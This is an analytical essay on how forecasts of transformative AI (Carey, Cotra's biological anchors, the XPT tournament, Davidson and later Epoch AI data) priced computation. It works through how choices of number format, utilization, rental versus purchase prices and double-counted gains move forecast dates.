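The two rates measure different things. The 4-year rate covers the previous 25 years and mixes floating-point operations with MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The 12-year rate comes from PassMark's benchmark scores, and Carey also quoted the 10 to 16 years that AI Impacts had found for single-precision peak speed. Neither rate measures the 16-bit matrix arithmetic that large training runs were starting to use.

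The cost of the largest run grows at the difference between the two trends. In orders of magnitude per year, that is

1/0.97 − 1/12 = 0.95 with the slow price trend

1/0.97 − 1/4 = 0.78 with the fast one

so the cost rises tenfold every 1.05 or 1.28 years. Carey gives 1.13 and 1.39 years, because his formula treats 0.97 as orders of magnitude per year when it is years per order of magnitude. The slip is small. He assumed that the largest run so far had cost $10 million and that no government would spend more than $200 billion on one, about 1% of US GDP. With the corrected rates, growth would hit that limit after 4.5 to 5.5 years, instead of the five to six he reported.

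The choice of price series hardly affects this result, because the runs were growing much faster than hardware was getting cheaper. Even if prices had stopped falling, the limit would have come after 4.2 years. In 2020 AI Impacts found that prices fell tenfold in about 17 years for single precision and in about 5 years for half-precision multiply-adds. The second rate suits AI training better and lies inside Carey's range.

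Carey also considered new specialized hardware that might make computation a thousand times cheaper on top of the normal trend, which would add three to four years. Some of that gain had already happened. Google was using its own AI chips, and the V100's peak was eight times higher on its tensor cores than in single precision. A price series based on single precision left these gains out, so a forecaster could easily have counted them as future gains.

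### What AlphaGo Zero cost

Carey's forecast depended more on its starting point, the cost of AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI had estimated that training the program took 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Multiplying this by a price from AI Impacts would have given anything from $50,000 to $5 million, and using the mistaken hourly figures on the same page would have given $5,000 to $500,000.

Instead he relied on two other pieces of evidence. The first was a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, that the hardware used to train the system cost as much as $35 million, though other projects used it too. Allowing for the sharing and for costs such as electricity, Carey estimated that the project's computation cost $10 million to $30 million. The second was the estimate described at the start, of $35 million for the final run at Google's public rate for its TPUs, or about $3 million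 after a tenfold discount. The two $35 million figures match only by coincidence, since one is the price of buying machines and the other of renting them for a single run.

The table shows what the same 1.6 × 10^23 operations would cost at each price. Cotra's row uses her 2020 price, explained below.

| Price used | FLOP per dollar | Cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, cheapest | 3.2 × 10^18 | $50,000 |
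| Cotra's 2020 price | 1.0 × 10^17 | $1.6 million |
| Carey, after the discount | 5 × 10^16 | about $3 million |
| Public TPU rate, one-third of peak | 3.3 × 10^16 | $4.8 million |
| AI Impacts, dearest | 3.2 × 10^16 | $5.0 million |
| Carey, public TPU rate | 4.6 × 10^15 | $35 million |

The cost in the last row looks too high. A customer paid $6.50 for an hour on a board of four TPUs with a peak of 180 TFLOP/s, so $35 million would have paid for 3.5 × 10^24 operations at full speed. OpenAI's count is less than 5% of that. AlphaGo Zero may have used its chips that inefficiently, or OpenAI may have counted too few operations. Or the $35 million may assume $6.50 per chip instead of per board, in which case the run would have cost about $9 million at the public rate and utilization would have been 18%.

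Carey's discount roughly cancels whatever caused this. His $3 million is close to the cost at the full public rate and normal utilization, and falls within AI Impacts' range. His final figure of $10 million is higher because it includes the experiments before the final run. By using hardware spending and rental prices, he avoided choosing a number format or utilization rate, but he had to guess a tenfold discount, which is at least as uncertain.

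### Cotra's price of computation

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked when a developer could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, she forecast the price of computation, how much a developer would spend on one run, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the operations needed. Multiplying the three gives the computation available each year, which she compared with a range of estimates of the computation required.

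These were her main assumptions about price:

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Utilization | about one-third |
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10^17 |
| Time for the price to halve | 2.5 years |
| Ceiling on FLOP per dollar this century | 10^24 |

The price of compute halves twice between 2020 and 2025, so the starting point in 2020 was 10^17 FLOP per dollar. The ceiling is 2.5 million times the 2025 value, and progress slows as FLOP per dollar approaches it.

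Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, quotes Cotra's later explanation that she had used the rental price of a V100, about $1 an hour. Neither Hadshar nor Heim gives the peak speed behind the calculation, but the result identifies it. At $1 an hour and one-third utilization, a V100 gives

| Number format | Peak, TFLOP/s | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Single precision | 15.7 | 1.9 × 10^16 |
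| Half precision, ordinary units | 31.4 | 3.8 × 10^16 |
| Half precision, tensor cores | 125 | 1.5 × 10^17 |

Only the last row is close to 10^17, and it would be closer with the peak rounded to 100 TFLOP/s. Cotra must therefore have used the half-precision tensor peak, or something near it. She also expected a future gain from moving to 8-bit arithmetic "rather than 16-bit", which is consistent with this. Her price is for achieved operations in the format developers actually used, so each operation is about a fifth of the single-precision price for the same chip and hour.

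The rental price is the weaker part. Google Cloud's *GPU pricing* still lists the V100, at $2.48 an hour on demand, $1.56 with a one-year commitment and $1.12 with a three-year one. Cotra's $1 is close to the three-year price. One-third of the tensor peak gives only 6 × 10^16 FLOP per dollar at the on-demand price, but 9.6 × 10^16 at the one-year price, which is almost exactly her figure.

Another of Cotra's estimates supports roughly the same price level. She priced AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, at about $1 million for 1.3 × 10^23 operations, or 1.3 × 10^17 per dollar. AlphaStar needed nearly as much computation as AlphaGo Zero, also a DeepMind program, for which Carey's figures run from $3 million to $35 million. The two forecasters therefore started from prices per operation that differed by a factor of at least two and a half.

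### Where the future gains come from

Cotra considered the price forecast the weakest part of her model. Hadshar quotes her calling it the estimate "most likely to be knowably mistaken", and Cotra had not interviewed any hardware experts. When she released the report in the post *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned more generally that many inputs weren't "pinned down well".

To check that continued progress was plausible, she listed improvements that might be available over about twenty years. Heim summarizes them as follows:

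| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chips designed for deep learning | 6 |
| Chip makers recover research costs over a longer period | 2 |
| Buyers spread the purchase price over a longer period | 2 |
| Economies of scale, specialization and optimization | 2 |
| All together | 144 |

A 144-fold gain in twenty years is a doubling every 2.8 years, slightly slower than the 2.5 years in her main forecast. The gain in the fourth row comes from using each chip for longer, which becomes worthwhile if progress slows. The same purchase then yields more operations. Measuring FLOP/s per dollar of hardware would miss this gain because it doesn't depend on a chip's speed or sale price.

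The 6 in the second row combines a factor of about 3 from spending less on communication with a factor of about 2 from lowering precision to 8 bits. Hadshar quotes Cotra's reasoning for the 3, which is that communication accounted for 70% to 80% of the cost of a GPU and a different design could bring it closer to the cost of the arithmetic. But if communication fell to the same cost as arithmetic, the total would shrink to between 40% and 60% of its old value, a gain of only 1.7 to 2.5 times, so a factor of 3 requires communication to become considerably cheaper than arithmetic.

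The factor of 2 for 8-bit arithmetic also looks a little high. The peak rate doubles, but when NVIDIA trained DeepSeek-V3 on recent chips, 8-bit arithmetic made training only 22% faster. A more conventional model gained more. Any overestimate has little effect on the 144-fold forecast, because the whole factor of 2 is only about a seventh of the improvement on a logarithmic scale. It would matter more if a forecaster assumed that such a gain could repeat every few years, since there are few bits left to remove.

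The factor of 3 is also somewhat at odds with the assumption of constant utilization, because a chip that can do more arithmetic for each byte it moves will probably reach a smaller share of its peak.

### The revision of 2022

In 2022 Cotra decided that her starting price had been wrong by nearly a factor of ten. Hadshar lists her three corrections:

| Correction | Factor |
|---|---|
| The A100 had replaced the V100 and did 2 to 3 times as much per dollar | 2.5 |
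| Large companies paid 2 to 3 times less than the rental price | 2.5 |
| Utilization had risen from about one-third to about one-half | 1.5 |

The factors multiply to 9.4. Applied to the 2025 figure, they give

4 × 10^17 × 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar

which is the 3.8 × 10^18 that Hadshar uses for Cotra's revised forecast. She arrived at it without new data for 2025, by correcting the 2020 price and keeping the old rate of progress. With the low ends of her ranges, the result would be 2.4 × 10^18, and with the high ends 5.4 × 10^18.

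Only the first correction concerns hardware. It equals the ratio of the A100's 16-bit tensor peak to the V100's, 312/125, so it would be right per dollar if an hour on each chip cost the same. In ordinary single precision, the A100 is only 1.2 times as fast, so the correction would be much smaller.

The second correction changes which developers the price fits. Before any further progress, the revised price is 9.4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. An A100 at half its peak performs 5.6 × 10^17 operations an hour, so at that price an hour costs about $0.60. Cottier and colleagues' estimates for BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model, imply about $0.69 an hour for owned A100s and $1.72 for rented ones. Cotra's revised figure therefore suits a company that owns its chips and bought them cheaply, but it understates the cost for one that rents, as many developers do.

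The third correction suited the dense models of the time, the best of which reached nearly half of their hardware's peak FLOP/s. Her original assumption of one-third would be better for recent mixture-of-experts models, since most have trained at 20% to 35% of the 16-bit peak.

Current hardware falls between the two forecasts for 2025. An owned GB200 in a large data centre gives about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar in 16-bit training, a little over four times the first forecast and a little under half the second.

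### What the required operations are

The other side of the comparison has conventions too, and forecasters have written less about them. Carey compared the growth of training runs with several milestones based on the brain. For one of them he asked how much computation it would take to simulate a human brain for the eighteen years of childhood. Using 10^18 FLOP/s, the median of estimates that AI Impacts had collected, he got

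10^18 × 365 × 18 = 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP/s-days

or about 7 million petaflop/s-days, some 3,500 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. At OpenAI's growth rate, the largest runs would get there within 3.5 years.

Carey linked the 10^18 to the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a detailed mathematical description of how a neuron fires. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 1.2 million operations per neuron per second, but the product is 1.2 × 10^17, about an eighth of the figure he gives. The V100's single-precision and tensor-core peaks differ by the same factor.

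The number format is also unclear. Simulations of this kind usually use 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, because rounding errors build up over many small time steps. OpenAI's totals count every operation equally, whatever its format. A 16-bit training run could therefore match the milestone in petaflop/s-days even if the same hardware would take eight or sixteen times as long to run the simulation. Carey used the simulation's size as a rough guide to how much computation intelligence needs, not as a prediction that anyone would run it. He also warned that the brain might use only a fraction of the computation needed to simulate it. The estimates he cited run from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s, so a factor of eight or sixteen is small by comparison.

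Cotra also started from the brain, but she was estimating the size of a neural network rather than a simulation. Carlsmith's study of the brain, published by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gives a median of about 10^15 FLOP/s for running one type of brain model. He cautions that this isn't a unique equivalent of what the brain does. Cotra's central estimate for the brain was also 10^15 FLOP/s. She multiplied this by ten because she expected 2020's network designs to be less efficient than the brain, which gave 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which the model does what a person does in a second.

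These calculations don't tie either figure to a number format, so the format depends on the hardware used for comparison. Carlsmith compared his estimates with a V100, at about 10^14 FLOP/s for $10,000, and with Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s for roughly $1 billion. The V100 speed is close to that chip's half-precision tensor peak, while the Fugaku speed is close to its LINPACK score, a measured rate in double precision.

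This makes the V100 look like 25 times better value than Fugaku, with 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar compared to 4 × 10^8. But in double precision the V100's peak is 7.8 TFLOP/s, or 7.8 × 10^8 FLOP/s per dollar, which is only twice Fugaku's figure. The remaining factor of two is easy to explain, because Fugaku's price covers a whole machine and six years of development, and its speed is measured rather than peak.

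Matching 10^15 FLOP/s would take ten V100s using Carlsmith's round number for the chip's performance, 64 using its single-precision peak, or 128 using its double-precision peak. Nobody knows which comparison is right. Neurons are noisy, so a few digits of precision may be enough to capture what they do, which would favour the tensor-core figure. Carlsmith's conclusion that existing computers covered the estimates he found most plausible holds whichever format is used.

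### From a brain to a training run

To get from the speed of a model to the size of its training run, Cotra used this formula:

**training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α**

F is the number of operations per subjective second, and H is the effective horizon, roughly how many subjective seconds the model has to act before it learns whether it did well. P is the number of parameters. K and α are constants from experiments on how a model's data requirements grow with its size, so K × P^α is the number of samples.

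She estimated P from F. In a simple network, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per forward pass. To allow for other designs, she assumed 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per pass and 0.1 to 10 passes per second. Dividing F by 30, which is near the middle of the resulting range on a logarithmic scale, gives about 3 × 10^14 parameters. Her median estimate for training compute was between 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP, depending on the horizon.

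As written, the formula counts the operations needed to run the model on each sample. Training takes about three times as many because of the backward pass, so either K includes a factor of three or the formula omits it. The factor makes little difference beside a range of seven orders of magnitude, but omitting it would be a serious error in an estimate of an existing training run.

Two sides of a forecast share a convention when the operations in the requirement are the ones whose price the forecaster has calculated. Both sides must count a multiply-add in the same way, and the price must reflect the speed that training achieves. The chip must also achieve that speed in a format in which the required number of operations would be enough. The first forecasts compare like this:

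| Comparison | Required operations | Operations available | Same convention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, limit on spending | growth in operations performed, any format | falling price of peak speed or benchmark scores | yes for growth, if the ratios between them stay constant |
| Carey, brain milestones | simulated brain, no format | growth in operations performed, any format | same unit, perhaps different formats |
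| Cotra, 2020 | network of about the brain's size, no format | one-third of a V100's 16-bit tensor peak | yes, if 16-bit training is enough |

Cotra's comparison is the most consistent of these. She counted a multiply-add as two operations, as Nvidia does, and reduced the peak to an achieved rate. The required format is less of a problem than it seems, because her data requirements came from experiments on neural networks, and such networks train well in 16 bits. Her later gain from 8-bit arithmetic makes the requirement and the price slightly less comparable, because a model trained in a shorter format may need more data to do as well, in which case the requirement should rise when the price falls. For 4-bit training, the measured losses suggest that the increase would be less than a factor of two.

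### The forecasting tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, in which 169 people made forecasts about risks and technologies. Eighty of them were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Some questions resembled inputs to Cotra's model, so the institute and Hadshar put the superforecasters' answers into it. Just over thirty superforecasters had answered each of these questions.

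The question on price was about the lowest cost, in 2021 dollars, of "1 GFLOPS with a widely-used processor" at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. This is a price per unit of speed, based on a chip's initial retail price. To compare it with Cotra's forecast, Hadshar had to convert it to FLOP per dollar, which requires an assumption about how long the chip is used. The median for 2024 converted to 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, compared with Cotra's revised 3.8 × 10^18 for 2025.

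Hadshar describes the conversion as going from petaFLOPS-days to FLOP per dollar and mentions no adjustment for utilization. The superforecasters' figure is therefore probably based on peak speed, while Cotra's is based on half of it. With AI Impacts' three-year life, 7 × 10^17 corresponds to

10^9 × 9.46 × 10^7 / (7 × 10^17) = $0.14 per GFLOP/s

If the conversion included one-third utilization, the forecast price was $0.045. Either price would have been higher than the $0.03 for the cheapest graphics cards AI Impacts had priced in 2017. This fits one forecasting team's notes, according to which five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data, and many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia table and predicted prices higher than those already available.

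Hadshar attributes most of the gap between the two figures to large companies' discounts, which Cotra had put at two to three times. But the gap is a factor of 5.4, so a typical discount of 2.5 times explains only about half of it on a logarithmic scale. If the superforecasters' figure is for peak performance, halving it to match Cotra's utilization would widen the gap to a factor of 11. The rest must come from the outdated prices, the number format (the question as Hadshar gives it doesn't state one) and the assumed life of the chip.

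The same ambiguity affects judgments about which forecast was more accurate. Hadshar compared both forecasts with an estimate by Epoch AI and concluded in 2023 that both were already inaccurate, but that Cotra's would necessarily prove closer. Cotra's forecast for 2025 could only have failed by 2023 if Epoch AI's estimate was above 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, which is hard to reach with rented hardware. An H100 running at its 16-bit peak gives 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar at $1.50 an hour, the bottom of the price range Denain and Wu later used for similar chips. Denain and Wu's assumptions about utilization and price give between 1.8 × 10^17 and 8.3 × 10^17.

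The superforecasters' median lies within this last range, and Cotra's revised figure is more than four times the range's upper end. The superforecasters were therefore closer for a developer that rents chips and trains in 16 bits, although they had answered a different question and relied partly on old data. Cotra was closer if one counts peak operations on cheaply bought hardware.

Hadshar found that the two sets of inputs led to different forecasts mainly because of the growth of spending, rather than the starting price. The speed at which prices fall mattered second most. The superforecasters' answers implied that prices would halve every 4.1 years, compared with Cotra's 2.5. Over twenty years, those rates give improvements of 29-fold and 256-fold. Hadshar attributes the short-run difference to Cotra's inclusion of gains specific to machine learning, such as lower precision and cheaper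 communication. Cotra's factor of 6 for these gains would account for most of the ninefold difference. The superforecasters had no reason to include them, since their question was about processors in general.

### Which hardware to follow

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, made a similar point in a discussion of Cotra's report. Her critics had noted that prices in the 2010s halved only about every 3.5 years, so her 2.5-year halving time assumed an acceleration. Kokotajlo replied that the relevant price was that of computation for large training runs, not computation in general. He said specialized chips, better networking and lower-precision arithmetic could make that price fall faster for perhaps ten years, but he didn't expect specialization to speed up the trend permanently.

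The evidence since then mostly supports him. For owned hardware training in 16 bits, compute per dollar improved ninefold from the V100 in 2018 to the GB200 in 2026. That is a doubling every two and a half years, which matches Cotra's rate, whereas AI Impacts' single-precision trend would have predicted a threefold improvement. Two chips are too few to establish a trend, but both are compared at 16 bits and both have tensor cores, so the gain doesn't come from a change of format or the introduction of tensor cores.

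*Transformative AI and Compute* raises a more basic doubt about such measures. Heim agrees with Carey that spending can't grow indefinitely, but he is sceptical of using AI Impacts' data to estimate the price trend. A computer needs logic to do arithmetic, memory to hold the numbers and connections to move them. FLOP/s per dollar describes only the logic, so two chips with the same peak FLOP/s and price can train a model at quite different speeds.

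In an appendix to the same work, Heim notes that a forecast like Cotra's relies on this one measure for its information about hardware. Cotra's utilization term allows for slow memory and connections with a single constant. That is adequate if chip makers improve processing, memory and connections together, or if programmers compensate when they don't. Heim still considers computation easier to quantify than the other inputs to AI, such as talent and data.

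As a remedy, he asked researchers to publish the number of operations in each training run, the number format, the type and number of chips and how they were connected, the software, the approximate cost and, ideally, the utilization. He suggested building a tool to record computation automatically and having conferences require the results. He accepted that existing estimates might be good enough for trends over several years if they were right within an order of magnitude. But without these details, nobody could tell how much of the growth in training runs came from better hardware and how much from larger budgets, and Carey's forecast depended on that split.

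Price series have since moved towards the hardware that AI developers buy. Epoch AI now calculates performance per dollar for 24 AI chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and others, weighted by sales:

**performance per dollar = total TPP of all chips sold in a quarter / total price of those chips**

TPP, a measure used in US export controls, multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Suppose buyers purchase 100 old chips with a TPP of 5,000 at $10,000 each, and 100 new chips with a TPP of 16,000 at $25,000 each. Together, the chips provide 2.1 million TPP for $3.5 million, or 0.6 TPP per dollar, which is between the old chip's 0.5 and the new chip's 0.64.

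This answers Kokotajlo's concern, because gaming cards and ordinary processors no longer affect the trend. Weighting by bit length also prevents a switch from 16 to 8 bits from looking like a doubling in speed. But the speeds are still theoretical peaks, and the prices cover only hardware. To use the series in a model like Cotra's, a forecaster would have to choose a number format to convert TPP back into operations, then supply a utilization rate, a working life and the cost of everything around the chip.

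## How far a convention moves a forecast date

A forecaster who uses a chip's peak speed instead of its achieved speed might overestimate the computation a budget buys by a factor of three. The forecast date will then be too early, and how much too early depends on how fast affordable computation is growing.

### Errors in the level

Suppose that a developer can afford C operations today, that this amount grows by a factor of g each year, and that training advanced AI takes R operations. The developer can afford the training run after T years, when C × g^T = R. Therefore

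**T = ln(R / C) / ln g**

If the forecaster overestimates C by a factor of k, the date comes out too early by

**shift in years = ln k / ln g**

R drops out, so the error costs the same number of years whether advanced AI is close or far away.

Growth can come from cheaper hardware, larger budgets and longer training runs. Forecasters often include algorithmic progress as well, since better algorithms reduce the operations needed for a given result, and call the product effective compute. This table gives the shift in years for three sizes of error:

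| What grows | Growth per year | k = 3 | k = 8 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware price-performance only, doubling every 2.5 years | 1.32-fold | 4.0 | 7.5 | 8.3 |
| Physical compute | 3.6-fold | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Effective compute | 10.7-fold | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The last two growth rates come from *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective on Cotra's forecast. A factor of 3 is about the error from assuming full utilization, 8 is the ratio between the V100's tensor and single-precision peaks, and 10 is slightly more than Cotra's 2022 correction to her own starting price. That correction would move the forecast date by about eight years if only hardware improved, but by only one at the growth rate of recent years. The 157-fold range of prices for a V100 would move it by 18 years if only hardware improved and by about two at the recent rate.

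The first row best fits the oldest forecasts of this kind. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the method to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who used the number of operations per second in a human brain to predict when advanced AI would arrive. A forecaster who extrapolates only the price of hardware has to get the level nearly right.

The table assumes a constant growth rate, but growth may slow. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2026 scenario about AI and Europe, projects that growth in the world's AI data-centre capacity, in gigawatts, will slow from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, the computing supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, uses a trend in which chips' performance per watt improves 1.26-fold a year. Together, the 2031 rate and this trend would increase total computing capacity 1.58-fold a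 year. If the largest training runs grew no faster than that and algorithms stopped improving, a tenfold error would move the forecast date by about five years. Conventions therefore matter more in a forecast for the late 2030s than in one for 2028.

### Errors in the trend

An error in the growth rate matters more the further ahead the forecast looks. The table compares Cotra's price trend with the slowest trend AI Impacts found in 2020, for single precision, and the fastest, for half-precision multiply-adds. The last two columns give the time needed to gain twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the distance Alexander thinks Cotra's forecast had to cover.

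| FLOP per dollar grows | Gain in 20 years | Years needed, prices alone | Years needed, with other growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every 17 years | 15-fold | 204 | 12.4 |
| Twofold every 2.5 years (Cotra) | 256-fold | 100 | 11.7 |
| Tenfold every 5 years | 10,000-fold | 60 | 10.8 |

The slowest and fastest trends differ by a factor of 8, the size of the V100's format gap, after a little over six years, and by a factor of nearly 670 after twenty. But a forecast that includes other sources of growth is much less sensitive to the choice of trend. The last column assumes that budgets, run lengths and algorithms together contribute 8.1-fold growth a year, or 10.7-fold when combined with Cotra's price trend. Hardware prices then account for only about an eighth of the growth on a logarithmic scale, and the choice of trend moves the date by less than two years.

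Cotra's halving time was a compromise, and *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* quotes her reasons for it. FLOP per dollar had doubled only every three to four years from about 2008 to 2018, but the older, faster trend had lasted much longer. A technical adviser had told her that the A100 was so much more powerful than the V100 that a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years might fit better. The critic found the last two arguments weak and gave an 80% chance that her hardware milestones were too optimistic.

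The adviser's argument depends on the number format. From the V100 to the A100, peak speed grew at a rate that would double it every 2.3 years for 16-bit tensor arithmetic, but only every 9.6 years for ordinary single precision. These figures measure speed rather than price, but either side could have cited the same two chips as support.

A reader of the critique doubted that anyone should extrapolate such trends for decades. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years and the world economy about every 25, so at those rates one factory would cost the world's annual output by about 2080. Another reader replied that factories had become more productive as they became more expensive, which kept the cost per chip fairly steady. This reply answers the objection for now but doesn't explain who could pay for the later factories.

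### Extrapolating a one-time gain

Switching to a lower-precision number format gives a one-time increase in FLOP/s. If the switch falls within the period a forecaster uses to measure the trend, that increase can look like faster growth.

Suppose single-precision FLOP per dollar grows tenfold every 17 years, and that within one five-year period developers also move from single precision to tensor cores, for an eightfold gain. Over those five years FLOP per dollar rises

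2.0 × 8 ≈ 16-fold

which looks like a tenfold gain every 4.2 years. Extended over twenty years, that trend predicts a gain of about 61,000-fold. The true gain would be 15 × 8 = 120-fold, because developers can make the switch only once. The forecaster has counted it four times and is wrong by a factor of 8 × 8 × 8 = 512. It would be better to multiply the level by 8 once and then apply the 17-year trend. Any later format change needs its own estimate.

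A growth rate measured over a short period can mislead even if the number format stays the same. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Growth was 6% a year until mid-2024, then rose to roughly a doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, including the GB200 and GB300. Over twenty years, 6% a year would give a threefold gain, 49% would give 2,900-fold and a yearly doubling would give a millionfold. Three years of data with one major change of chip generation can't establish which of these is closest to the long-term rate.

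Epoch AI's weighting by bit length should prevent changes of number format from affecting the trend, but it doesn't fully do so for the GB300, whose FP4 arithmetic is unusually fast. Epoch AI credits the GB300 with about 200 times the performance of the P100, a 2016 chip. That ratio is right for FP4, but for 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic the ratio would be about 130.

This noticeably affects the trend, since the GB300 made up about half of spending in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI rates it that quarter at 2.33 times the performance per dollar of an H100, compared with 1.76 for the GB200. With its 8-bit rate, the GB300 would score only about 1.55, lower than the GB200 it followed. Refitting Epoch AI's quarterly data with that score gives growth of about 40% a year instead of 49%. Over twenty years, the gain would be roughly 900-fold instead of 2,900-fold. The lower growth rate is still within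 Epoch AI's interval, but one chip's unusual format accounts for much of the difference between doubling times of 1.7 and two years.

### Counting the same gain twice

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, which extended Cotra's model, defines effective compute as software multiplied by physical compute. The software factor includes all algorithmic progress. If one operation with 2025 software achieves as much as ten with 2020 software, it counts as ten operations relative to 2020.

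Gains from lower precision could count as hardware progress or algorithmic progress. Chip makers add FP4 units, but researchers also have to find ways to train in FP4 without damaging the model. A forecaster can count the gain twice if researchers measure algorithmic progress in dollars or chip-hours, because the gain then appears in both algorithmic progress and the price of hardware. If researchers instead count the operations needed to reach a fixed score, a shorter format doesn't reduce the count, so the gain appears only in the price of hardware.

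Cotra avoided this problem because her main source, a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, counted operations. It found that a 2019 image-recognition network needed about 44 times fewer training FLOP than AlexNet to match AlexNet's performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) instead measures the price of running a model at a given level of benchmark performance, which it finds has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year. It attributes the fall to economic forces as well as to better hardware and algorithms. A forecaster who multiplied that rate by the growth in FLOP per dollar would count the hardware gains twice.

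Counting FP4's theoretical speedup of 2.7 under both hardware and algorithms would credit it with a 7.3-fold gain, three to four times the 1.7 to 2.4 that remains after allowing for the poorer training. With effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year, this overstatement would move a forecast date by about half a year. Including the speedup in two growth rates would also repeat the error in every later period.

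Mixture-of-experts models can cause an error in the other direction within the same calculation. Forecasters who count operations attribute all of these models' saving per token to algorithms. But Beam's steady MFU was only about half that of Llama 3 405B, so leaving utilization unchanged would overstate the cost saving from a model like Beam by about a factor of two.

A forecaster can also count the length of a training run twice. The length belongs in the calculation if spending means the price of the hardware, because the same chips do more work in a longer run, but the cost of the run's chip-hours already includes it.

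### How the forecasts compare with the record

Davidson's main addition to Cotra's model was a feedback loop. As AI automates more research tasks, it speeds up progress in hardware and algorithms, which leads to more capable AI. According to Alexander, this moved the median date for artificial general intelligence from 2053 to 2043.

In 2025 John Crox reviewed Davidson's model using newer growth rates from Epoch AI, and Alexander applied the comparison to Cotra's forecast as well. He judges that both forecasters were close on spending and on the price of computation, though they left out the growing length of training runs. Their main error was algorithmic progress, which they had put at about 30% a year. Epoch AI's figure was 200%, or threefold growth. They expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. (By coincidence, 3.6 is also the growth in physical compute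 alone on Epoch AI's figures.)

Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. The operations needed to match AlexNet had halved about every 16 months, so efficiency had grown 68% a year. She assumed a slower rate because researchers could optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not for transformative AI. As Alexander explains, later research found that the measured speed of progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet was an easy one. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for about 30% of her error and the choice of evidence for the rest.

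This error grows by a factor of 2.3 each year, the ratio of threefold to 1.3-fold annual growth. After two and a half years the forecast is off by a factor of 8, the same error Cotra would have made by confusing the V100's two peaks. After five years it is off by a factor of 65. None of the usual disagreements about utilization, format or rental prices is that large on its own.

The finding that the price assumptions were close applies only to their rates of improvement. Epoch AI's doubling times for FLOP/s per dollar run from 2.07 years for GPUs used in machine learning to 2.95 years for the top GPUs, and Cotra's 2.5 years is within that range. But Epoch AI's series mostly use FP32 peaks and purchase prices, whereas Cotra priced achieved 16-bit operations on a rented chip. The two measures can improve at the same rate and still give different amounts of compute per dollar.

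Her levels were further off, but not by enough to change the conclusion. An owned GB200 gives 4.3 times her original figure for 2025 and a little under half her revised one. With effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year, these errors move a forecast date by about seven months and four months, respectively.

Actual training runs provide another check. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth in the computation used for frontier language models at 5-fold a year since 2020, and growth in training costs at 3.5-fold. If both rates describe the same runs, FLOP per dollar grew

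5 / 3.5 = 1.43-fold a year

This includes any changes in format and utilization, which a series of peak speeds would leave out. Cotra assumed 1.32-fold a year. Over five years the two differ by a factor of 1.5, so her price trend was somewhat slow but close.

The claim that algorithmic progress explains the late date is harder to accept in full. Epoch AI's growth rates alone move the date in Davidson's model from 2040 to late 2034, not to 2030 as Alexander writes. Crox got to about 2030 by also cutting the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP. This 5,000-fold cut is equivalent to 3.6 years of growth at 10.7-fold per year. The cut rests on his estimate that AI systems from late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which he admitted was hard to support with data.

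Crox's forecast date is less sensitive to conventions because of how he derived his lower requirement. He estimated the effective compute behind existing systems and multiplied it by the assumed distance to full automation. If his count of today's operations is three times too high, the requirement is too high by the same factor, and the date stays the same. Cotra derived the requirement from the brain, so an error in the price of computation would not cancel out.

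Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast in early 2026. Hobbhahn, who had measured utilization for Epoch AI, had criticized her for using a single value each for the price trend and algorithmic progress. The critique quoted above made the same objection and concluded that the true uncertainty was wider and the dates later. But a reader pointed out that more uncertainty about growth also makes early dates more likely, and the evidence so far supports that point.

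### Conventions in forecasts of 2025 and 2026

Recent forecasters say more about their units than Carey or Cotra's critics did, but they don't all use the same units, and "H100-equivalent" has more than one definition.

| Source | Unit | Number format | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, 2025 | H100-equivalents by TPP, and FLOP | FP16 for FLOP | 20% to 40% |
| Epoch AI, compute by developer | H100-equivalents by peak speed | 8-bit | none |
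| Epoch AI, chip prices | TPP per dollar | highest-scoring | none |
| Europe 2031 | gigawatts | none | none |

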